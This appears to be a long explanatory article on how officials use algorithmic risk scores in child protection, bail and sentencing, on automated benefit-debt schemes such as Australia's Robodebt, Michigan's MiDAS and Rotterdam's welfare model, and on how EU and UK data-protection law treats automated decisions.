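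Some of their reasons were sound. The tool had no information about the current allegation, so it could not register a fresh injury or a parent who had just stopped treatment. Staff dropped one referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. Other reasons rested on mistakes. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use them. They also ignored the probabilities on the same screen, which showed that the scale was only a ranking. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and even those scoring 20 had only a 35% chance.

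The two reversals may understate the scores' influence. Fewer than 207 referrals had scores, and a transcript would not show whether a score led a worker to take an allegation more seriously without saying so. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but Grimon and Mills found almost none in a county where children's outcomes improved. The recordings were also made soon after the county introduced the tool, which it has since updated. In the larger trial that produced the transcripts, access to scores made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals.

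### An effect that faded

In another large western county, the effect appeared among low-risk rather than high-risk referrals. From December 2021, the county's software could display a risk score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference to estimate the score's effect in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They report that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the low-risk cases they accepted to a less intrusive form of assessment, but did not investigate more high-risk referrals.

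The effect weakened after the early months, even though staff consulted the tool increasingly often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the tool or learned to disregard it. These explanations have very different implications for whether the county should keep paying for it, and the data do not show which is right.

The screen also gave each score a coloured category. Referrals just above the line between orange ("high") and red ("very high") were more likely to lead to an investigation than those just below it, though their estimated risks were almost the same. Most of the other colour changes had no effect. Moving from "very low" to "low" appeared to reduce investigations, which makes little sense and suggests that some of these estimates are noise.

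The study is best treated as suggestive. Haim and Vaithianathan set out to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but they say the county's timestamps did not let them distinguish morning meetings from afternoon ones before the launch. After the launch, the two teams handled somewhat different referrals. Vaithianathan also leads the development of such tools.

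### Why similar tools produced different behaviour

| County | Who saw the score | When they saw it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county | Team of about five | Before discussing the allegation | Different children investigated, same total |
| Northampton | Supervisor | With the case records | More placements and services at the highest risk |
| Douglas | Team | After reaching a first view | Very few visible reversals |
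| Western county | Supervisor leading up to three caseworkers | During the meeting | Fewer low-risk investigations, at least at first |

Timing is the most promising explanation for the contrast between the two Colorado trials. In one, the score came before the discussion and could shape it. In the other, the Douglas teams saw the score after they had agreed on a decision, and it is easier to explain away a number than to reopen an argument with five colleagues. No one has tested this directly by varying the order within one agency, though the experiment would be cheap. Showing the score early also gives a wrong score more chance to mislead.

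The stage of the decision limits what officials can do with a score. Hotline staff choose whether to investigate, and the law sometimes makes that choice for them. In the Colorado trial county, a clear allegation of sexual abuse required an investigation however low the score, while a long family history did not justify one if the new allegation fell short of legal neglect. Northampton's supervisors could respond to a high score with more than another visit, including services and placement. Hotline decisions can still affect much later ones. Allegheny's investigators never see the score, yet Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that after the county adopted the tool, the gap between Black and white families in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 percentage points, about half the original gap.

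Officials may also have been considering how much an investigation would help a child, not just the child's risk. Grimon and Mills think workers in the Colorado trial county did this. The agency there had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new referral, and another visit might do little for them, however high their risk. If they are right, a flat relationship between scores and decisions could reflect good judgement.

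Teamwork alone does not explain much. Colleagues can object when someone relies too heavily on a score, but in Douglas County they also helped one another dismiss it. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced some disparities more, but they could not show that larger teams prevented more harm, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

In both Colorado counties, staff had information that the tool lacked, such as whether a caller seemed trustworthy, whether a child had moved in with a new step-parent, and whether a family already had a counsellor. The trial county had deliberately kept the current allegation out of the model and used worked examples to teach staff what the tool left out. Grimon and Mills argue that this showed workers where their own judgement was most needed. Douglas workers also had three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the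 materials or did not know what the scores meant. Douglas workers used their extra information mainly to defend decisions they had already made.

Managers can matter more than any of these details. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports on research by Bosk and Feely, who interviewed caseworkers and supervisors in two states that used the same risk assessment. The assessment was meant to make outcomes depend less on which worker a family got. But the two states' agencies applied it in drastically different ways, so the same facts could still lead to different outcomes depending on the state.

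### Judges who returned to old habits

The earlier evidence comes from courts and is mostly disappointing. After Kentucky's 2011 law told judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found only a small increase in the share of defendants released. Judges changed how they set bail at first, then drifted back towards their earlier practice. The law set a presumption against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override it and often did. Missed hearings and new arrests before trial rose.

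Kentucky judges overrode the recommendations unevenly. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise Albright (2019), who found that the state's racial gap widened after the law for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants gained more from a lenient rule. Judges also overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across regions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because allowing for regional trends removes much of the difference between counties that Albright counts.

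The Kentucky results complicate the case for giving officials more discretion. Judges there could depart from the score and did so systematically, so defendants with identical scores were not treated equally. Albright later found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases, separately from the information in the score. One explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Elected judges have an obvious reason to value that protection, which may help explain why labels and defaults affect officials more than numbers do.

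In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people convicted of nonviolent felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges did not always follow the scores, and they seemed to rely on them less as the years passed.

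Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so being young raised the score, but judges have long been more lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame. A statistician looking only at reoffending would count each of these lenient sentences as a mistake. A more accurate score would not have resolved the conflict, because the judges were weighing blame as well as risk, a distinction Mayson defends. If Virginia wanted leniency for young offenders, it could have written that into the response rule.

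The newest evidence on the Public Safety Assessment comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that providing the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, meaning better matched to what defendants would do if released. Replacing the judge with either the assessment or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate, though the language model is now several generations old and was tested as a substitute for the judge rather than as an adviser. The trial evaluated only one judge, a serious limit that Grimon and Mills point out when comparing it with their own trial.

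### Deferring too much and overriding badly

Psychologists call undue deference to an automated system "automation bias." It can lead an official to miss a dangerous case because the system did not flag it, or to act on a mistaken flag despite evidence against it. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and override a recommendation that was right. Researchers can seldom tell from ordinary records which has happened, because the records contain only one score for each case. To separate good overrides from bad ones, they need to know when the system was wrong.

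A fault in Allegheny County's hotline tool made that possible. After the tool launched in August 2016, some of the database queries it ran during a call wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. Fogliato and colleagues obtained the correct score for each referral and compared it with the one staff had seen. They studied 12,680 referrals from before the launch and 10,946 from the launch to the end of 2017.

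Staff did not simply follow the wrong scores. Among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the screen had shown too low a score as when it had shown the correct one. Staff could open the same family records that the tool drew on, and they had heard the caller's account, so they could notice trouble that the displayed score did not reflect. But the glitch did not affect referrals at random. If it mostly affected families with some other worrying feature, staff might have investigated them whatever the screen showed.

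The mandatory label had more influence. When the tool wrongly displayed it, the odds of an investigation roughly doubled, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, and report that staff correctly overrode the tool in most cases. They also found that, after the launch, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% among referrals whose correct score called for the label and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. After accounting for the label, they found no clear overall sign that decisions had come to follow the score itself more closely.

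After the launch, the agency accepted 17% of investigated referrals for services, up from 14%, so the shift towards high scorers did not overload investigators with groundless cases. Unlike Kentucky's judges, Allegheny's staff did not override the tool more often for one racial or income group than for another.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which examines the same glitch, reports that senior screeners consistently sent more referrals for investigation than junior and temporary staff did, even when the referrals had the same characteristics and displayed scores. That does not establish which group was right. Allegheny's screeners had little chance to find out, or to learn when to trust the score, because they did not learn what happened to the families they sent for investigation or turned away, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note. The county could send each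 screener a short list of outcomes every few months.

Officials can also respond more to errors in one direction than the other. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012) of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to become more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but to discount it when it was mistakenly high. The errors were therefore more likely to shorten a sentence than to lengthen one. Other officials, afraid of missing a dangerous case, might respond more to recommendations that are mistakenly high.

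### When a score changes the aim

Even an accurate score that officials understand can distort a decision by making one consideration more vivid than the rest. A judge deciding on bail has to balance the risk of a new crime against the harm of detention, but sees a number only for the risk.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested how much a risk score changes decisions, using 2,140 members of the public. Some participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. The researchers measured both participants' risk estimates and their decisions, so they could separate a change in the estimated risk from a change in how much weight participants gave that risk.

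The scores improved participants' predictions but also changed how they weighed risk when making decisions. In the bail task, people who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The loan result deserves more attention than it usually gets, because caution about this kind of investment leaves people without help. An agency that shows its staff a default risk beside each grant application may unintentionally reduce the aid it gives.

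The participants were not officials, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail or deny anyone a loan. Trained staff with a settled sense of their job may be less swayed by a score, and the workers in Grimon and Mills's trial did not respond to the tool by investigating more families or focusing on those with high scores. In Douglas County, however, two decisions changed after a high score, both towards intervening.

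An authority can check its own staff for this effect without a laboratory. It would ask officials to record how risky they think each case is, show them scores for a random half of the cases, and compare decisions at each level of perceived risk. If officials refuse more people at the same perceived risk when they see a score, showing scores has changed the policy. The authority could then also show officials the harm of refusal, such as the wages and housing a defendant is likely to lose from a month in jail.

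## What happened when algorithmic findings became debts and fraud penalties?

Staff in the child-protection trials could disregard a score. Benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and South Africa left far less room for judgement, treating a mismatch between two databases as a debt, fraud or a reason to refuse payment unless the person could disprove it. The Netherlands used a predictive model to choose whom to check and then applied a very harsh rule for recovering money, while Rotterdam's model only referred people to an investigator. The harm in each place could have come from the model, the rule for acting on its results or the underlying law, and the remedy depends on which of these caused it.

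### How Robodebt created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme later known as Robodebt. Its software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total, so the department spread it evenly across the fortnights.

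Suppose a claimant named Leah earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, and that Leah has reported everything correctly. (All sums in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.)

| | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
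|---|---|---|
| Income in each of 13 fortnights at work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income in each of 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | $500 | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Her annual income of $26,000 and the division by 26 are both correct, but the debt is false because she did not earn $1,000 in any fortnight. A 10% penalty, which the department often added, would bring the debt to $6,435.

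Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme explained in Austaxpolicy that it suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out how the department calculated the debt of one student, Deanna Amato. She earned $24,811 from a café in the year to June 2012 and began full-time study in February 2012. The department divided her earnings by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced the income she had reported with that figure and claimed $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10. When it eventually checked her real earnings, it found that she had been overpaid by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid by $482.83 in another.

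### The checks that disappeared

For years, the department had matched its records with the tax office's and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, described how Robodebt changed this in an overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They looked through each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details of each payment. Robodebt's designers planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible.

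The burden of proof moved to recipients, who had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. It averaged the income of anyone who did not reply. It also averaged the income of people who confirmed that the annual total was right, without warning them that it would do so.

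In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would become the usual method. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

Amato's case came under a later version of the scheme, in which a compliance officer handled the cases of people who had not replied. The officer checked her file, left two telephone messages on consecutive days and raised the debt less than an hour after the second. Under the department's manual, officers had to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough if nobody explained the discrepancy. They could rely on the income a person had reported at the time only if they could verify it in conversation with that person. The letters to Amato had gone to an address she left in 2014. She learned of the debt from her accountant after the department had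 taken her $1,709.87 tax refund.

After she sued, the department wrote to her employer and her bank. The employer replied within a week and the bank within two. Robodebt had skipped this check to save money. After the check, the department reduced her debt to $1.48 and waived it.

Robodebt failed because its response rule turned an unexplained discrepancy into a debt. A poor predictive model was not the cause, since Robodebt did not need a predictive model. Nor was the Social Security Act, which required the department to use actual fortnightly income. Adding an officer did not help Amato, because the officer had to follow the same response rule.

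### Legal warnings before and after the launch

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, doubted as early as 2014 that averaging was lawful. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. Cabinet approved the proposal it received the next month, which did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

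In 2017, after newspapers began reporting false debts, a departmental lawyer advised that averaging was permissible "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, was investigating the scheme at the time and decided not to question its legality in his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

On appeal, tribunal members set aside a number of debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent the department draft advice that the averaging practice was unlawful. The department did not ask for a final version or act on the advice.

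The government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached a similar conclusion in September 2019. Two months later the government conceded Amato's case. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. In its order, quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the court called the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

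### Who answered for Robodebt

In July 2023, the Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, failed in his duty to ensure cabinet was properly informed. In the commission's view, he should have asked why a warning he received about the law in February was gone by March. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the commission's finding that a later minister, Stuart Robert, defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right".

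The Royal Commission also referred six people, including Morrison, to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell misled colleagues in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared Morrison and the other three. They did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

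The Royal Commission considered whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister, while the anti-corruption investigators considered whether he had been dishonest. The investigators accepted that he had relied, as ministers usually did, on the departments' assurance about a proposal that was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget.

The two inquiries also disagreed about what officials believed. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that several officials did believe this, because staff had long used averaging when they could find no better evidence. But those staff had searched for evidence first, while Robodebt averaged people's income without a search. If the Anti-Corruption Commission is right, an unlawful rule reached cabinet with only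 a few people acting dishonestly. The investigators thought competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped it.

In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials involved in Robodebt had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but only those still employed there could be fined or demoted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that formal disciplinary declarations could also be made against people who had left.

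Taxpayers have paid the compensation for Robodebt. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, and in 2020 it announced refunds and cancelled the unpaid debts. A first class-action settlement added about $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that supported a further claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knowingly or recklessly misused their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved another $475 million to settle that claim, so it was not tested at trial.

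SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, so the average would be roughly $3,500 after the litigation funder's commission. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

The scheme also saved only $406 million of the $4.7 billion the government had expected, according to the Royal Commission findings reported in InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). Private debt collectors, who worked on commission, received $11.6 million, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*.

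### All-or-nothing recovery in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards childcare fees and pay the rest themselves. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the system had flagged a case. An official who does not know the reason for a suspicion cannot test it and can only search the file for something wrong.

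A small problem could have ruinous consequences. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the fees, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For instance, a family with a €10,000 allowance and a €200 gap in its receipts could have to repay the full €10,000. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

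Accounts of the affair differ on how much the algorithm mattered. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) links the false accusations against more than 20,000 families to a machine-learning system. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that worked on the same investigation, writes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. This caution is justified, because the authority also pursued whole groups of parents who had used a particular childcare agency.

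The model also had a serious fault: it used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk factor. Removing nationality would have changed which families officials examined, but it would not have reduced what a family with a missing receipt had to repay. Reducing that amount required the authority or the courts to interpret the law differently.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the recoveries. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data-protection regulator fined it €2.75 million over its use of nationality data and €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist. The state has promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, in a compensation programme that has run for years and cost billions of euros.

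### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia and automated the accusation of fraud. From October 2013, its MiDAS software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. Claimants had ten days to reply. If they missed the deadline or chose the wrong answer, the software could issue a finding that they had deliberately lied.

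The finding triggered repayment, interest, and a penalty of up to four times the amount overpaid. The software could also spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over its weeks, which produced the same kind of false discrepancy as Robodebt.

The agency ended fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings that were wrong |
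|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even then, the agency wrongly accused 44% of the people it found guilty, so having staff review cases did not solve the problem.

The response rule is mostly to blame. A conflict between two records can show that one is wrong, but neither that conflict nor an unanswered message can show that a person meant to deceive. The penalty under state law then multiplied the cost of each mistake. The legislature has since barred the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by computer. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the person acted intentionally.

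Claimants settled a federal lawsuit over the agency's procedures in 2017. In a separate case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million, which, as in Australia, came from public funds.

### When an investigation is itself a burden

From 2017 to 2021, a model scored Rotterdam's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 factors, including age, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of their appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 high scorers a year. A city director told reporters that staff always assessed them and made the final decision about benefits.

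In 2021 the model selected Pepita Ceelie, who is 61 and chronically ill, for investigation. Investigators asked why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. They closed the case after more than five months and found no wrongdoing. An earlier investigation in 2015 had also found none. She told the Pulitzer Center that the investigations had driven her to suicidal thoughts. Investigators visited other recipients at home, where they reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

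Reporters let Ceelie enter her own details into a reconstruction of the model. Her score rose from an average 0.35 to 0.64, which counted as high risk. Changing the entry for sex from male to female raised her score by about a tenth of the scale.

The model was also only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random, according to the city's evaluation, as reported by Lighthouse Reports. If random checks found a breach in 10 of every 100 households, checks guided by the model would find one in 15, and the other 85 households would still have to gather their bank statements. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations in which accidental breaches counted as "fraud", so a high score did not show whether someone had cheated or misunderstood a form.

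The rules on what counted as a breach mattered at least as much as the quality of the model, though a better model would have spared some people an investigation. The city investigated Oran, a 35-year-old whose real name the reporters withheld, because it was checking single men, not because of his score. It deducted €6,000 from his benefits to cover a documented family loan and related fines, and he needed three years and two court appeals to clear his name and get the money back.

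Rotterdam issued 2,400 benefit penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021. In between, it relaxed its rules on gifts from family and on adults living together. Those changes may explain more of the fall than the model the city used to select people for investigation, because the model supplied at most a third of investigations and remained in use until 2021. The pandemic may also have reduced enforcement. The city suspended the model after its public auditor warned of biased results. By 2023 it was choosing people at random, which spreads the burden more fairly but doesn't make an investigation less unpleasant.

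### Automatic exclusion in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month to adults with almost no income. Since April 2022, its regulations have required people to apply online and have often made the result of an automated check final. The checks search applicants' bank accounts and government databases for income.

Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. An applicant who borrowed 700 rand from a cousin to buy food could appear too well off for help. Appeals were online too. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. He attributes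 the fall to the new application process, but the same regulations also lowered the income limit, so software did not cause the whole fall.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026. An appeal normally suspends the order, so the High Court's ruling did not by itself restore anyone's grant.

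The bank check could work as designed and still exclude someone with nothing to live on. In Australia, officials had departed from a statute that protected people with irregular earnings, so Amato could rely on that statute in court. In South Africa, the harmful rule was in the regulations, so applicants had to rely on the constitution. Their litigation concerns what the rules should be and does not seek to punish any official for writing them.

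### The case for automated detection

Benefits agencies do lose large sums. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that it overpaid about £9.5 billion in 2024/25 through fraud and mistakes by claimants and its own staff. No agency could check every claim by hand. People who report their income honestly can reasonably complain if others can hide theirs with little risk. Matching records can also catch an innocent overpayment before it grows into a debt the person cannot repay.

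The US Treasury said in October 2024 that it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments in a year, including $1 billion from using machine learning to identify cheque fraud faster. Stopping a stolen cheque usually protects the person it belongs to and does not require the agency to presume anyone guilty. Such figures can be unreliable, because an agency has to estimate what it would have lost otherwise and may leave out the cost of false alarms. Robodebt's planners counted debts as savings before anyone had proved they were owed.

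These cases therefore favour using software to find discrepancies, provided that the agency then has to prove the debt or the fraud. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend a ban. It also wanted agencies to give people a clear route to review and to open their business rules to independent experts. Opening the rules would have been especially useful in Australia, because an accountant could have spotted the flaw in averaging.

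The UK has tried to combine wider detection with a human decision. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions can require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit. A person must decide what to do about a match, which is not itself a finding of fraud. This requirement is separate from the limits that data-protection law places on automated decisions. The Act also strengthens the department's powers to collect debts, including by letting it take money directly from bank accounts. The government expected the Act to save £1.5 billion over five years.

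The requirement is an improvement on MiDAS, but Robodebt also had a person handling Amato's file. Much will depend on what officials must find out before they act. Universal Credit normally stops when a claimant has more than £16,000 in savings, but the rules disregard some compensation, and an account may hold money that belongs to someone else. A bank's match may not show either. Officials will catch the mistake if they have to establish whose money it is, but they will probably repeat it if they are allowed to treat an unanswered letter as confirmation.

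## When does the law treat the algorithm's output as the decision?

The UK's new bank-matching power requires a person to decide what to do about each match. Few uses of algorithms have their own rule, but data-protection law in the EU and the UK makes a general distinction between decisions that software makes and decisions that people make with its help.

When the law treats an algorithm's output as the decision, the person affected has special rights, which usually include asking a human to look at the case and contesting the outcome. If an official made the decision after considering a score, only the ordinary law applies, including the official's general duties and any right to appeal.

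Suppose Northfield's software had served the notice ending Maria's tenancy without anyone looking at it. Under UK law, the council would have to tell her about the decision, let her respond, and give her access to a human who could intervene. If an officer had clicked "approve" first, the council could argue that it owed her none of this, even though the same score had led to the same notice. The law therefore needs a test of how much the officer must do before the decision counts as the officer's own.

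### The European rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It binds public authorities as well as companies, and a separate EU directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal courts. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

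The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 applies only if all three are met:

- There is a decision, a term the court reads broadly.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
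- The decision has a legal effect on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

In Rotterdam, a high score led only to an investigation. It is uncertain whether an investigation alone affects someone significantly enough to meet the third condition, though Pepita Ceelie's five months under suspicion suggest that it can. If courts held that it does not, many models that select people for checks would fall outside Article 22. Canada's guide avoids this problem by treating the launch of an investigation as a decision.

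The CJEU describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an authority can breach it even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Benefits and child-protection agencies rarely make contracts with the people they assess, and consent means little when someone needs the money, so authorities mostly depend on legislation. The CJEU held that such legislation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. It must also require measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Germany is stricter about administrative decisions, and allows full automation only where legislation permits it and the official would have had no discretion.

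An authority might try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign off each output. Under guidelines that European data regulators adopted in 2017, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

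### A credit score that was already a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

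The CJEU rejected that division and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how it was calculated.

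The judgment makes it harder to argue that only the last human to handle a case is responsible. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". The lender remains responsible for its own refusal, so two organisations can owe duties to the applicant over one refused loan.

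The same reasoning could apply between public bodies. Suppose a national agency in an EU country scored tenants for local councils, and the councils ended the tenancies of nearly everyone the agency marked as high-risk. The agency would probably be making automated decisions even if a council officer signed every notice. It would then need legislation that authorised its scoring and protected the tenants.

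Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision when sent to one bank but only as information when sent to another. This is sensible, since a score that nobody follows harms nobody, but it is awkward for an agency that may not know how its customers use its scores.

The court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. In Allegheny County, outside the EU, staff investigated 82% of the children covered by the high-risk default. A European court might conclude that 82% falls short of "almost all", even though the default evidently changed many decisions.

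It is also less clear how the judgment applies when one authority both produces and uses a score. The CJEU was worried about a gap between two organisations, which doesn't arise when a single authority holds all the information. A court could then simply ask whether the authority's official was meaningfully involved.

### Explaining the logic

The GDPR entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit agency would not explain the result properly.

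The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The agency could instead explain how much the outcome would have changed if the personal data had been different. Maria, for instance, would learn more from being told that her estimate would have been 22% without the two late payments than from seeing the model's equations.

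If an organisation considers the details a trade secret, it must submit them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May of that year and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

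Under the ruling, a public authority can no longer refuse to explain an automated refusal just by citing its supplier's secrecy. However, the right to an explanation is firmly established only for automated decisions, so an authority that adds a reviewer to each case may avoid both the explanation and Article 22's other safeguards. This gives authorities a motive to call a brief check a human decision, so courts have reason to examine such claims closely.

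### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

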